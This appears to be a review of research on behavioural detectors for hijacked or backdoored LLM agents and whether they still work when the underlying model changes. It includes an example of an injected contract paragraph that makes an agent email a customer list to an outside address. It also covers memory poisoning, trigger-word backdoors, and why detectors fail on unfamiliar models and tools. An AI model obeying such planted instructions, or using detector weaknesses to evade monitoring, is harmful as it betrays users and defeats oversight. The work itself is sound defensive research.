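# Do attack detectors for LLM agents still work when the model changes? Evidence, hold-out tests and explanations of failure

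## What is a behavioural attack detector, and why might a new model break it?

An LLM agent combines a large language model with software, called a harness, that lets the model use tools such as a mail client, a file search or a payment service. Given a request, the model picks a tool, the harness runs it and returns the result, and the model picks again until the task is complete. Agents read a lot of material written by strangers, so an attacker can plant a sentence in a web page or document that makes an agent act against its user. A behavioural attack detector looks for signs of such an attack in the record of what the agent did. Developers usually build these detectors from the sessions of a few language models, but the organisations that run agents change models often. A detector may therefore have to work on sessions from a model that was not among those few.

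Suppose a user asks an email assistant to summarise a supplier's contract and email back the main points. The contract contains a paragraph telling any AI system that opens it to find the customer list and send it to an outside address. If the model complies, the session log looks roughly like this.

| Step | Tool | Arguments | Result | Seconds since last step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | search_files | "supplier contract" | one file | 1.8 |
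| 2 | read_document | the contract | 9,400 characters, planted paragraph included | 2.1 |
| 3 | search_files | "customer list" | one file | 2.4 |
| 4 | send_email | outside address, customer list attached | sent | 1.9 |
| 5 | send_email | the user's address, summary | sent | 3.0 |

Each row is a tool call. One run of an agent on one task is a session, and the ordered record of its calls is the trajectory. Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, write a trajectory as τ = (s₁, …, sₘ), where each step sₜ = (aₜ, uₜ, oₜ) contains the tool's name, the arguments and the result. Many harnesses also log times. Without the planted paragraph, the same request would have produced only steps 1, 2 and 5.

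This attack is an indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker hides instructions in something that a tool returns. Memory poisoning targets the notes that many agents keep from one session to the next. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes how a single hostile entry can influence an agent long after it is written. *Trojan Hippo* (Das, Piet and colleagues, 2026) studies a version in which one crafted email plants an entry that lies dormant until the user brings up a sensitive subject. In a backdoor attack, someone tampers with the agent's training data, model or tools before the task begins, so that a trigger sets off hidden behaviour. *Cross-LLM Generalization of Behavioral Backdoor Detection in AI Agent Supply Chains* (Sanna, 2025) tested simulated backdoors that left the model's weights unchanged. Sanna put three to five malicious examples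 into the agent's context to imitate poisoned training, and swapped in tools that copied data to a simulated outside address.

### What a detector reads

The idea comes from intrusion detection on ordinary computers, where Forrest and colleagues spotted malicious activity from the sequence of system calls, or requests to the operating system, that a program made. An agent's trajectory contains more kinds of information: the names and order of the tools, how often each is used, the pauses between calls, the size of the inputs and outputs, and the text itself.

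The simplest detector is a fixed rule. The rule in *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (Leong, 2026) flags a session when the agent reads its memory and later sends something out. The pattern a detector relies on is called its signature. This rule has no weights to fit, but a person chose it after studying certain agents and attacks.

Most of the cross-model evidence concerns classifiers that use hand-designed features. Sanna reduces each session to 51 numbers: ten on timing, 15 on the sequence of actions, 12 on tool use and 14 on data flow. These include the average pause between steps, the number of distinct pairs of consecutive actions, the number of file reads and the ratio between input and output sizes. A random forest, which takes the majority prediction of many decision trees, learns which combinations of these numbers are associated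 with attacks. Abbasi and colleagues use only ten features, none of which refers to a specific tool. Examples are the length of the trajectory, the share of calls that write or send something, and the average length of the results.

A sequence model processes the calls in order, so it can learn ordering patterns that nobody specified. Abbasi and colleagues train a small recurrent network of about 22,000 parameters on the tool names in order, together with their ten features. They also train a transformer on an embedding of each step, a list of numbers that a language encoder computes from the tool name, arguments and result.

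A language model can also act as judge. AlignmentCheck, a part of Meta's LlamaFirewall that Abbasi and colleagues also tested, gives a model the original request and the steps taken so far. The model decides whether the newest step serves a purpose unrelated to the request, and one such step is enough to flag the session. Like the fixed rule, the judge needs no training on agent sessions, whereas the classifier and the sequence model learn what counts as normal behaviour entirely from their training sessions.

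### Scores, thresholds and alerts

A trained detector gives each session's trajectory τ a score f(τ), and a higher score means more suspicious behaviour. The usual measure of a detector's quality is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen attacked session scores higher than a randomly chosen unattacked one. It depends only on the order of the scores. An AUROC of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is no better than guessing, and below 0.5 means the detector tends to score unattacked sessions higher than attacked ones.

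To act on the scores, an operator needs a threshold θ, and the detector raises an alert whenever f(τ) ≥ θ. Abbasi and colleagues, for instance, set θ so that 80% of the attacked sessions in the training data score above it, and then leave it fixed. Two rates describe what follows. The true-positive rate (TPR), or recall, is the share of attacked sessions that raise an alert, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of unattacked sessions that do. Neither depends on how common attacks are. Precision, the share of alerts that are real attacks, depends on it heavily. If π is the share of sessions that are attacks, then

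precision = π · TPR / (π · TPR + (1 − π) · FPR).

Suppose a detector catches 90% of attacks and flags 5% of normal sessions, and 1% of sessions are attacks. Out of 10,000 sessions, 100 are attacks, and the detector flags 90 of them. It also flags 495 of the 9,900 normal sessions. So 90 of the 585 alerts are real, a precision of about 15%. With the same two rates, precision would be about 95% if half the sessions were attacks, and under 2% if one in a thousand were.

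Published test sets fall towards the end of that range where detectors look better. In the eleven evaluations of trajectory detectors that Abbasi and colleagues audited, attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test samples. Half of Sanna's test data are attacks, and the best detector has a precision of 92.9% on that data. For a company with 10,000 sessions a day, 1% of them attacks, Sanna projects 93 caught attacks and about 703 false alerts a day, a precision of 12%.

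A detector's precision also depends on which unattacked sessions it is tested on. One classifier in Abbasi and colleagues' tests, with an AUROC of 0.879, has a precision of 7.6% when 2% of sessions are attacks. Its precision is 11.7% if the unattacked sessions are all plainly harmless, and 3.9% if they are all "hard negatives", harmless sessions that resemble attacks. Leong's rule separates successful attacks from failed ones with an AUROC of 0.956, but every session in that comparison was poisoned. An agent that looks something up in its memory and mails it for legitimate reasons matches the rule just as well. In a test across 13 models, the rule flagged between 24.7% and 57.6% of harmless sessions, and its precision was at most 3.85% when 1% of sessions were attacks. In the revised version of the paper, Leong withdraws the earlier claim that the rule makes a deployable detector.

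### What it means for a detector to transfer

Training a detector on sessions from a set of models S yields a scoring function f_S and a threshold θ_S. The question is how well these perform on sessions from a model m outside S when the harness, tools, tasks and attacks stay the same. The new model may be a larger or smaller version from the same family as a model in S, a member of a different family, or the product of a vendor not represented in S. There is no reason to expect the same answer in every case.

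A detector's performance can change with the model because the model helps determine the trajectory. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Is Behind the Harness?*, treat a trajectory as a random draw from a distribution that depends on the model, the harness, the local environment, the deployment conditions and the task. Changing the model may therefore shift the distribution for both normal and attacked sessions. This can change the detector's true- and false-positive rates, and measuring by how much requires sessions from the new model. Rare attacks are a different problem, because when only the attack share changes, both rates stay the same and the formula gives the new precision without further experiments.

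If the detector transfers fully to model m, m's attacked sessions still score higher than its normal ones, and the threshold θ_S still falls between the two groups.

A detector may also still rank a new model's attacked sessions above its normal ones but have the wrong threshold, and AUROC does not show this. For example, normal sessions of the models in S might score between 0.1 and 0.3 and attacked ones between 0.6 and 0.9, with the threshold at 0.5. If the new model makes more calls for any task, its scores might rise to between 0.55 and 0.7 for normal sessions and between 0.8 and 0.95 for attacked ones. The AUROC is still 1, but every session now raises an alert, so precision drops to the share of sessions that are attacked, one in a hundred.

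Abbasi and colleagues measured a milder version of this when they tested their embedding-based detector on tools and domains of work missing from its training data. The same model generated all the sessions. The AUROC stayed between 0.904 and 0.959, but at the old threshold the false-positive rate rose from 0.1% to between 4.6% and 10.6% in three of the domains, and recall fell from about 80% to 34.5% and 62% in the other two. An operator can correct either error by moving the threshold, but needs sessions from the new setting to know where to put it.

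If a detector no longer ranks attacks above normal sessions, changing the threshold won't help. Abbasi and colleagues trained detectors on AgentDrift, a collection of synthetic sessions, and tested them on recorded runs from AgentDojo, another security benchmark. Every detector scored near chance, with an AUROC between 0.47 and 0.52. Either the detectors missed a signal in the new sessions or there was none to find. To determine which, the researchers trained the same designs on AgentDojo sessions and tested them on other AgentDojo tasks, where they reached AUROCs between 0.741 and 0.996. This within-target control shows that the new sessions did contain a signal, although not much of one for the weakest designs.

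Some studies report accuracy instead of AUROC. Low accuracy on a new model can mean that the detector's scores no longer rank attacks above normal behaviour, or that they still do but the threshold is wrong for that model. If half the test data are attacks, a detector that guesses is right about 50% of the time, and so is one whose threshold is so low that it flags everything. Either problem could explain the 49.2% accuracy that Sanna reports for detectors moved between six models.

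A detector is a finished object made up of features, fitted weights and a threshold, and its recipe is the procedure that produced it. If a team refits the same recipe to each model's sessions and gets good results every time, the recipe has transferred, but no detector has been carried over from one model to another. A recipe that transfers is useful to an operator who can collect labelled attacks on a new model before switching to it, but not to one whose new model goes live today. Sanna puts the requirement at 200 sessions per model, half of them attacked.

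### Models are recognisable by what they do

The most direct evidence that a change of model might disturb a detector, even when the tools and the attack stay the same, comes from fingerprinting, which tries to identify the model behind an agent from the agent's behaviour. *Known By Their Actions* (Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models in the same browser harness on the same 1,050 tasks, which involved answering questions from Wikipedia or finding products on Amazon. A script in each page logged clicks, scrolls, key presses and their times. A classifier built from decision trees then used 41 features of that log, and none of the text the models wrote, to predict which model was running the agent.

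The researchers scored the classifier by F1, which combines precision and recall for each model. Averaged over the 14 models, F1 was between 73% and 79% on the four sets of tasks, where guessing would give about 7%. The paper's headline figure of 96% is for the most recognisable model, Seed-2.0-Lite, on one set of Wikipedia questions. For GLM-4.6V-Flash, F1 was only 45% on one of the shopping sets. How easily the classifier recognised a model had almost no correlation with how often that model answered correctly (r = 0.14).

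The classifier relied mostly on timing, especially the variability of the pauses between events, the average gap between clicks and the delay before the first action. Because pauses might reveal the server that runs a model and not the model itself, Lugoloobi and colleagues ran three open-weight models on two serving engines and tested a classifier trained on one engine on the other. With all timing features removed, it still scored between 70% and 73% from the actions alone, against 33% for guessing. The test was small and did not vary the hardware, but it suggests that actions alone contain a good part of the information that identifies a model. Tests with random delays between actions also support this. The delays greatly reduced the performance of a classifier trained on undisturbed sessions, but one retrained on delayed sessions largely recovered by relying more on where agents click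 and which keys they press.

In the same study, the recipe transferred to a second harness but the fitted classifier did not. With six of the models on the second harness, the recipe worked as well as before, at about 80%. A classifier fitted on one harness and tested on the other scored between 10% and 21%, about the same as guessing, because it had learned how a given model behaves in a given harness. For the same reason, *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) provides weaker evidence about models. It tells seven commercial and open browsing agents apart by their typing, scrolling and mouse movements, but each agent is a whole product that combines a model and a harness.

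Coding agents show a similar pattern. Wang, Xie and colleagues gave 24 models from eight families the same coding tasks, designed to show whether an agent checks its edits, how it recovers from a temporary failure and what it does when the specification contradicts the tests. They identified the model correctly in 91% to 99% of cases, using separate reference data for each of three harnesses. In *AgentTrace*, Zhao, Wu and Zhang (2026) deliberately provoked failed tool calls and studied how the model repaired them. They could not tell the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 from the 70-billion one by the first failure alone, but could do so 93% of the time by the order of the repairs. A change of size within one model family may therefore affect a detector that reads sequences.

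These studies used either a single harness at a time or tasks chosen to bring differences out. Differences between models look more modest in ordinary sessions. Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, gathered 345,667 public trajectories and analysed a sample of 27,803, from 80 models and 50 harnesses. They statistically removed the average effect of task and harness, then kept only features that were stable for a model, held across tasks and differed between models. Of 211 features that describe actions, 31 passed, though a feature could pass if differences between models accounted for only a tenth of its remaining variation. So only a minority of the measurable features of an agent's actions are dependable signs of its model, and these drift with time. For example, newer models state a plan more often as they work (r = 0.42 with release date). The next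 model an operator installs is therefore likely to differ in a consistent direction from the models a detector was trained on.

A detector can pick up such habits in two ways. The first is from an unbalanced training set. In the AgentDojo recordings that Abbasi and colleagues used, a single version of GPT-4o contributes 81.3% of the hijacked sessions, while the harmless ones come from a different mix of models. A classifier trained on these data could score well partly by recognising GPT-4o. The second remains even when the data are balanced, because a detector measures what is unusual against the habits of the models it was trained on. Sanna illustrates the timing features with an agent that pauses for 2.3 seconds between steps normally and 0.05 seconds when backdoored. A classifier that has learned to treat short pauses as a warning will wrongly flag a model that is faster or runs on faster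 hardware.

A detector also can't reliably recognise when a session comes from a model that was not in its training data. Lugoloobi and colleagues left out one model at a time from training and tested whether a classifier could flag its sessions as unfamiliar. The AUROC was above 0.6 for most models and highest for GPT-5.4, at 0.84. But Seed-2.0-Lite, the easiest model to identify when it was included in training, scored below 0.5 (worse than chance) on three of the four sets of tasks.

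Even so, a detector may still work on a new model. The features that identify a model may differ from those that identify an attack, and some attack steps are the same for every model because the task requires them. For example, if the attacker's address is stored only in the agent's memory, and the agent can reach that memory only through a logged tool, it must read the memory before it can send anything to that address. Leong found this order in all 289 successful attacks across four models. A rule that detects this order is therefore likely to keep working when the model changes. But it also causes false alerts, because harmless sessions follow the same order when the user asks the agent to mail something it has stored.

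## Does a detector trained on one model's sessions work on another's?

Sanna ran the most direct test of this question for attacks. Detectors classified 92.7% of sessions correctly when the sessions came from the model they had been trained on, but only 49.2%, no better than chance, when they came from a different model. How much we can conclude from these figures depends on how Sanna obtained them.

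### The experiment

Sanna used six models from five vendors, in the versions available in November 2025: GPT-5.1 and the open-weight GPT-OSS 120B from OpenAI, Claude Sonnet 4.5 from Anthropic, Grok 4.1 from xAI, Llama 4 Maverick from Meta, and DeepSeek Chat V3.1. All requests went through OpenRouter, a service that offers many vendors' models through one interface. The agents did equal shares of web research, data analysis, coding and multi-step planning. There were 1,198 sessions, about 200 per model, half of them normal and half backdoored.

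Sanna simulated the two kinds of backdoor mentioned earlier. In the one imitating poisoned training data, certain words in the request, such as "confidential" or "employee records", triggered the hidden behaviour. The agent then opened sensitive files, collected their contents and put a summary in its answer. Sanna reports an average of 12.3 file reads for these sessions, against 2.1 for normal ones. The other kind used tampered tools for reading files, fetching web pages and querying databases, and the maximum duration rose from 4.1 to 12.3 seconds.

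For each model, Sanna converted the sessions into the 51 features described earlier, trained a random forest on 160 sessions, half of them backdoored, and held out 40 for testing. Sanna then tested each of the six forests on sessions from all six models, which gives a 6×6 matrix with training models as rows and test models as columns. The six diagonal cells measure performance on the forest's own model, and the other 30 measure transfer to a different model.

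Detectors trained and tested on the same model's sessions had accuracies from 82% for GPT-5.1 to 100% for Llama 4. Across the 30 pairings of different models, the highest accuracy was 54.0%, for a detector trained on GPT-OSS and tested on GPT-5.1. Because OpenAI developed both models, Sanna suggests that models from one vendor share some behavioural patterns.

The best transfer accuracy, 54.0%, is no sign of a family resemblance between models from the same vendor. If 30 people tossed coins to classify 200 balanced sessions each, the best of them would usually get about 57% right. I use 200 sessions because 54.0% is exactly 108 out of 200 and can't come from a single run on 40 test sessions, where accuracy moves in steps of 2.5 percentage points. Sanna probably scored the transfers on all of the target model's sessions, which would be legitimate because the forest had trained on none of them,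 though the figure could also be an average over several runs. With only one pair of models from the same vendor, the experiment could hardly have found a family resemblance.

### Do differences in timing explain the failure?

Sanna's explanation starts from how much each feature varies between models, measured by the coefficient of variation:

CV = σ / μ,

where μ is the feature's average over the six models and σ its standard deviation. Suppose four models pause for one second between steps, a fifth for two seconds and a sixth for six. The average is 2 seconds, the standard deviation about 1.8, and the CV about 0.91. Sanna calls a feature stable if its CV is below 0.2 and unstable if it is 0.8 or more. By this measure, half of the ten timing features are unstable, compared with three of the other 41. None of the 15 sequence features is unstable, and eight are stable. Sanna concludes that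 the forests relied on timing, which differs from model to model, and that this caused the failure.

Differences in timing could plausibly explain why a random forest detector fails on a new model. Each tree in the forest compares features with fixed cut-offs, such as a pause of three seconds. If a new model takes longer than that on every step, that comparison sends all its sessions down the same branch and no longer helps separate attacks from normal work.

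But the CV doesn't measure how well a feature detects attacks. A feature can have a very different level in each model and still rise whenever a session is backdoored, and a steady feature may be useless. Four of the features that Sanna lists as most stable have a CV of 0.000, including the spread of input sizes and the number of dependencies between steps. Averages that agree so exactly across six different models most likely belong to features that never changed, which can't help detect anything. The two most variable features are the number of mentions of sensitive data (0.918) and the spread of output sizes (0.896), and neither measures timing.

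Sanna also argues that backdoors look different in each model. For each feature, Sanna computed Cohen's d, which is the difference between the averages of backdoored and normal sessions divided by their pooled standard deviation. The feature with the largest effect was different for each of the six models.

| Model | Most telling feature | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | complexity of the data flow | 0.294 |
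| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | how evenly calls are spread over the tools | 0.269 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | largest ratio between input and output sizes | 0.325 |
| Grok 4.1 | average duration | 0.222 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | unpredictability of the next action | 0.184 |
| DeepSeek Chat V3.1 | variety of pairs of consecutive actions | −0.333 |

Only Grok's is a timing feature, which fits badly with the claim that timing dominates the forests' decisions. The effects are also small, as Sanna acknowledges. For bell-shaped distributions, a d of 0.3 means a random backdoored session has a higher value than a random normal one about 58% of the time.

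Effects of this size could be noise. With 100 sessions in each class, the d of a feature that backdoors don't affect has a standard error of about 0.14. If 51 such features were independent, the largest absolute d among them would typically be about 0.35. Many of Sanna's features overlap, which lowers that figure somewhat, but every value in the table is below 0.35. Chance would also put a different feature at the top for each model. The table is therefore weak evidence that the six models express backdoors in six different ways.

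The small effects also make it harder to explain the 92.7% accuracy, which Sanna attributes to the combination of many weak signals. If all 51 features were independent and bell-shaped, with the same spread in both classes, and each was as strong as the strongest in the table, the best possible classifier would be right about 88% of the time. Yet the forest for Llama 4 was right every time. The forests must have used something that a difference in averages doesn't capture, perhaps particular combinations of features or a close resemblance between individual training and test sessions.

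The number of file reads described for the attacks also doesn't match the measured effects, unless a few sessions had an enormous number of reads. Even if only half the backdoored sessions were of the kind with 12.3 reads, the averages for backdoored and normal sessions would differ by about five. A d no larger than 0.33 would then require a standard deviation of at least 15 reads, when a normal session has about two.

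Removing the ten timing features, retraining the forests and recomputing the matrix would test the timing explanation directly, but Sanna does not report doing this. Removing the features might not have restored transfer, because Lugoloobi and colleagues could still recognise models from their actions after removing all timing information.

### Why the gap vanishes when every model is in the training data

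Sanna compared the single-model forests with three alternatives. Pooled training fits one forest to the combined training sessions of all six models. Voting runs all six single-model forests on each session and takes the majority verdict. Model-aware training is pooled training with a 52nd feature, the name of the model that produced the session.

| Strategy | Accuracy on same model | Accuracy on other models | Reported gap (points) |
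|---|---|---|---|
| Single-model | 92.7% | 49.2% | 43.4 |
| Pooled | 89.8% | 89.8% | 0.0 |
| Voting | 62.8% | 62.8% | 0.0 |
| Model-aware | 90.6% | 90.6% | 0.0 |

Sanna presents model-aware training as a practical solution to the cross-model gap, but the zero gaps follow from the experiment's design. A gap between familiar and unfamiliar models can exist only if some test model is missing from the training data. For a single-model forest, five of the six are missing. The pooled forest is trained on all six, so there is no test model m outside S, and the same number goes in both columns. The same is true of model-aware training, and of voting, where one of the six forests always comes from the model under test.

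Neither 89.8% nor 90.6% is therefore an estimate of how well the detector would perform on a seventh model. *Your AI Agents Have a Blind Spot*, Sanna's account of the study for software teams, lists the 90.6% in a column headed "Cross-Provider", next to the 49.2% of the single-model detectors, so a reader could easily think the fix works on a vendor the detector has never seen. In the research paper, Sanna is more careful and says that a new model has no protection until someone has collected enough training sessions from it. Yet Sanna also recommends pooled training, with its 89.8%, to organisations that often add new models. Those organisations would need to know how a pooled detector trained on five of the models performs on the sixth, which the same data could have shown. Leong ran a test of that kind on nine models and got an AUROC of 1.000 on six of them.

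The comparison does show that one forest can learn to detect these backdoors in six models at once, with accuracy two or three points lower than a separate forest for each. Nearly all the improvement comes from having every model in the training data. Adding the model's name raises accuracy by only 0.8 points over pooling, or about two sessions in a test set of 240. Sanna reports a significance test comparing model-aware training with voting, where the difference is 28 points, but none comparing it with pooling. The data therefore don't support Sanna's conclusion that a detector for several models needs the model's name as an input.

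Differences of a point or two mean little here because the published figures are slightly inconsistent. For the model-aware detector, Sanna reports that 7.0% of backdoored sessions escape detection and 7.1% of normal ones raise an alert. With equal numbers of each, the error rate would be about 7%, but the reported accuracy of 90.6% implies 9.4%. The recall for Claude is 92.5%, which would mean detecting 18.5 of the 20 backdoored sessions in a test set of 40. Some of these numbers must come from different sessions or a different detector than those described. The 43-point gap is too large for these inconsistencies to matter.

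Voting fails because five of the six forests were trained on other models, and they overrule the sixth about a third of the time. If those five guess at random and the sixth is right 92.7% of the time, a majority vote with ties settled by a coin toss is right about 63% of the time. Sanna measured 62.8%. On a new model, all six forests would have been trained on other models.

### What an accuracy of 49% can hide

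An accuracy near 50% on balanced data can come from random guesses or from a threshold so misplaced that the detector flags everything or nothing. AUROC would help to tell these cases apart, but Sanna's tables contain only accuracy for the transfers, with no AUROC, recall or false-positive rate.

In *Your AI Agents Have a Blind Spot*, Sanna writes that a detector trained on GPT raises false alarms on Claude's different timing and misses real threats. Frequent false alarms would fit a threshold that is too low for the new model. Missed attacks alongside them would suggest that the detector has also become worse at scoring attacks above normal sessions. But Sanna has not published error counts showing how common either problem was.

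The accuracies give some weak evidence that the detectors put nearly all of a new model's sessions in one class, and some that they guess at random. The best of the 30 transfers is closer to 50% than one would expect from independent guessing. Detectors that put nearly all sessions in one class would produce this, because they score almost 50% every time. But the 30 results aren't independent, since cells in the same row share a forest and cells in the same column share test sessions. The voting result favors random guessing, which it matches almost perfectly, though a suitable mix of forests that flag everything and forests that flag nothing could produce it too.

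Anyone who computes the missing AUROCs should do so separately for each new model, because combining models can lower the AUROC if the detector's scores run on a different scale for each. *Exposure Is Not Commitment* (2026) found this effect when it combined two test sets that differed in attacks and tasks. It tested monitors that try to predict, before an agent acts, whether an attack will succeed. One of them, which reads the model's internal activations, had an AUROC of 0.756 on new attack templates and 0.837 on a new set of travel tasks, but only 0.724 on the two sets combined, because its scores ran on a different scale in each set.

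For Sanna's forests, this would need only the scores they gave to the existing sessions. The code is public. The journal version's abstract describes the dataset as public too, but the paper's closing notes list the sessions as available on request.

### Servers and repeated tasks

Each model ran on its own provider's hardware, so the pause between two steps includes network delay and server load as well as the time the model takes to answer. Sanna acknowledges that the data can't separate these, and proposes running the models on identical machines to do so. Until someone does, part of the failure may come from the change of server. That would still matter to an operator, because switching vendors usually means switching servers too. It would also mean that a detector could fail when the same model moves to a new host, and might transfer better between two models on the same machine than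 Sanna's matrix suggests. However, only ten of the 51 features measure timing, so the change of server can't explain the whole failure unless the forests depended heavily on those ten.

Some tasks may also appear in both the training and the test data. Sanna split each model's sessions at random, keeping the two classes in balance, and describes no step to prevent this overlap. If tasks did recur, a forest could have scored well by matching test sessions to tasks in its training data. Abbasi and colleagues cite MCPShield, a study of detectors that use tool calls, in which random splits raised AUROC by up to 25.8 points compared with splits that kept tasks apart. Overlap would also explain how the forests could be nearly perfect when no single feature differs much between the classes.

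The trigger words could have a similar effect, because a request that mentions confidential files or employee records may lead an agent to open more files even without a backdoor. Unless the normal sessions include many such requests, a forest can appear to detect the attack when it has only learned to recognise the type of request.

Both problems would inflate the 92.7%, so the true loss from changing the model may be smaller than 43 points. They don't explain the 49.2%, because training the forest on another model's sessions with the same tasks or trigger words should, if anything, have raised that figure.

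### What an operator can take from the result

An operator who fitted one of these forests to a single model, kept its threshold and then switched to another of the six models would still have had no useful protection against these backdoors. The average over 30 transfers was below 50%, and even the best was close to 50%. Sanna's figures don't show whether a few normal sessions from the new model would be enough to reset the threshold, or whether the detector would need labelled attacks and complete retraining, which would take much more work.

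Evidence from a related problem, predicting whether an agent will fail its task, suggests that transfer between models is possible. In *Automata from Agent Traces*, Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026) compared four models on identical customer-service tasks from tau2-bench, a public benchmark. They mapped which action follows which in the agents' records and used features of each position on the map as predictors. They report that features computed for individual models transfer across all four.

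Cho and colleagues also found that a single map, built from the records of all four models, contained every step that any of them took. They see this as evidence that the tools, tasks and prompts shape the possible paths more than the model does. But all four models contributed to the map, so the result doesn't show whether it would cover a new model's steps. Two models can also follow the same paths at very different frequencies and speeds. Detecting task failure also differs from detecting an attack, which the attacker may try to hide.

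## When transfer fails, is the model to blame, or the tools, tasks and test data?

When a detector fails on sessions from a new source, the language model is seldom the only thing that has changed. The tools, the tasks or the wording of the attacks may also differ, and any of these can cause a failure that seems to come from the change of model. Abbasi and colleagues measured several of these causes in an October 2026 audit.

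Abbasi and colleagues reviewed eleven published evaluations. Three made no change between training and test conditions, and the other eight made limited changes, such as to the tasks, the kinds of anomaly or a fifth of the tools. None of the changes they list is a new language model for the agent, but their review was not systematic, so they may have missed a study that made that change. Six of the eleven evaluations had neither a test on data from a second source nor a within-target control, and the other five had only a partial one.

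### The two benchmarks behind the audit

Abbasi and colleagues used two public collections of sessions in their experiments. One, *AgentDrift* (Pinjari and Saint-Germain, 2026), contains 12,536 synthetic sessions in five domains: email, banking, web browsing, coding and medical records. A single model, Llama 3.3 70B, wrote each session in one reply, including the tools' results and a label for every step, so no agent ever ran. In 5,536 of the sessions, the agent follows an injected instruction for at least one step. The rest are 4,000 ordinary sessions, 1,500 in which the agent refuses the instruction, and 1,500 hard negatives. Each of the 103 tools belongs to only one domain.

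*AgentDojo* (2024) is a simulated environment with 97 tasks and 629 security test cases, in which real models call working tools for office work, banking, travel and team chat. After each run, a fixed check of the environment determines whether the attack succeeded, for example by looking for a sent email or a money transfer (*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, 2026). Abbasi and colleagues took recorded runs of OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and 2.0 Flash. After dropping runs with fewer than two tool calls, they had 2,294 hijacked runs and 392 harmless ones.

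They trained five kinds of detector. Two are logistic regressions, which multiply each feature by a weight and add up the results. The behaviour-only regression uses the ten features that don't refer to a specific tool, and the combined regression also uses the number of times a session calls each tool. The third and fourth are the small recurrent network and the embedding-based transformer described earlier. The fifth is a text classifier that assigns weights to words and word pairs from the whole session, including the injected text.

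### New tasks do little harm if the tools stay the same

Abbasi and colleagues define tool coverage as the share of tool calls in the test data whose tool also occurs in the training data:

κ(D; V) = Σ_τ Σₜ 1[aₜ ∈ V] / Σ_τ m(τ).

D is the test set, V is the set of tools used in the harmless training sessions, and m(τ) is the number of calls in session τ. 1[aₜ ∈ V] equals 1 if the tool called in step t is in V, and 0 otherwise. The email assistant's hijacked session had five calls. If the training sessions included search_files and send_email but not read_document, four of those five calls would use a tool in V, and coverage would be 80%.

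When the team kept 35 AgentDrift tasks out of training, the combined regression's AUROC rose by 0.023 and the recurrent network's fell by 0.020. Neither change was distinguishable from zero. AgentDrift also reuses its fictional users and companies. Because of this overlap, Pinjari and Saint-Germain could classify 86.1% of test sessions correctly just by looking up each session's user and contacts in the training data. But when Abbasi and colleagues removed the overlap, they found no measurable drop in any of 25 comparisons.

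New tasks can reduce a detector's performance far more, as Zavrak found in *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026), which Abbasi and colleagues call MCPShield. Zavrak used RAS-Eval, a benchmark with 80 tasks and 34 tools. One neural network used only metadata (the tool's name, a number computed from the arguments, and the length of the response). Its AUROC was 0.898 with a random split but 0.640 with a task-disjoint split, in which no task appears in both training and test data. The AUROC of a network that used embeddings of the arguments and responses fell less, from 0.992 to 0.891.

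Zavrak's explanation is that different RAS-Eval tasks use different subsets of the tools. A network given only metadata can memorise which tools go with each task, but this doesn't help on new tasks. The AgentDrift results fit this explanation. All the tasks in an AgentDrift domain draw on the same tools, so coverage stays at 100% when the tasks are new. A regression on tool counts alone scored 0.788 on new tasks, compared with 0.777 on the standard split.

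In RAS-Eval, the model is also tied to the label. Eight models produced the harmless sessions, but every attack ran on one, GLM-4-Flash, so a detector could do well by recognising that model. To test this, Zavrak trained a classifier on metadata to pick out GLM-4-Flash among the harmless sessions. Its AUROC was 0.41, worse than guessing. Zavrak acknowledges that the text of the responses could still reveal the model. A task-disjoint split doesn't remove this risk, because GLM-4-Flash supplies the attacks in both the training and the test data.

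### What happens when the tools are new

To isolate the effect of new tools, Abbasi and colleagues hid the names of randomly chosen tools in AgentDrift's test sessions and left the rest unchanged. The detector treats a hidden tool the same way as one that never occurred in training. The table gives the AUROC of the two regressions as more tools are hidden.

| Tool coverage | Behaviour-only regression | Combined regression |
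|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.830 | 0.879 |
| 77.5% | 0.830 | 0.853 |
| 48.3% | 0.830 | 0.825 |
| 22.5% | 0.830 | 0.800 |
| 0% | 0.830 | 0.787 |

At full coverage, counting the tools improves the regression. This advantage is gone by the time about half the calls use unknown tools, and at lower coverage the combined regression does worse than the one that ignores tool names. The recurrent network is the best of the three at full coverage, with an AUROC of 0.936, but the worst at zero coverage, with 0.674. The thresholds from training also fail, as the false-positive rate rises from 19.2% to 65.7% for the combined regression and from 4.5% to 73.7% for the recurrent network.

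The same Llama model generated all the training and test sessions, so none of the drop in AUROC from 0.936 to 0.674 comes from a change of model. But a team that saw this drop after switching to a new model and new tools at the same time might well have blamed the model.

Removing a whole domain from the training data, along with all its tools, gave similar results. The recurrent network's AUROC on the removed domain was between 0.639 and 0.736, and the combined regression ranked below the behaviour-only regression in all five domains.

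### Why unfamiliar tools look like an attack

The combined regression shows most clearly how this happens. It gives each session a score called a logit, and a higher logit means a more suspicious session:

g(τ) = w_A · z_A(τ) + w_B · z_B(τ) + b.

Here z_A(τ) contains the tool counts and z_B(τ) the ten behavioural features. w_A and w_B are their learned weights, and b is a constant. Before fitting, the regression standardises each feature by subtracting its average μ over the training data and dividing by its standard deviation σ.

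Now take a session that uses only new tools. Its count for every known tool is 0, which becomes −μ/σ after standardising. These values are the same for every such session, whatever the agent did. If c stands for the list of them, the score is

g(τ) = w_B · z_B(τ) + (w_A · c + b),

and everything in the brackets is a constant.

Adding a constant to every score doesn't change their order, so the ranking now depends entirely on the behavioural weights w_B. Those weights were fitted together with the weights on the tool counts. Suppose that in training the number of send_email calls already carried most of the useful information about sending. The regression could then fit the data with little weight on the general share of sending calls. When a mail tool with another name replaces send_email, almost nothing in the detector responds to sending. The behaviour-only regression was fitted without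 tool counts, so its weights had to capture the information about sending during training.

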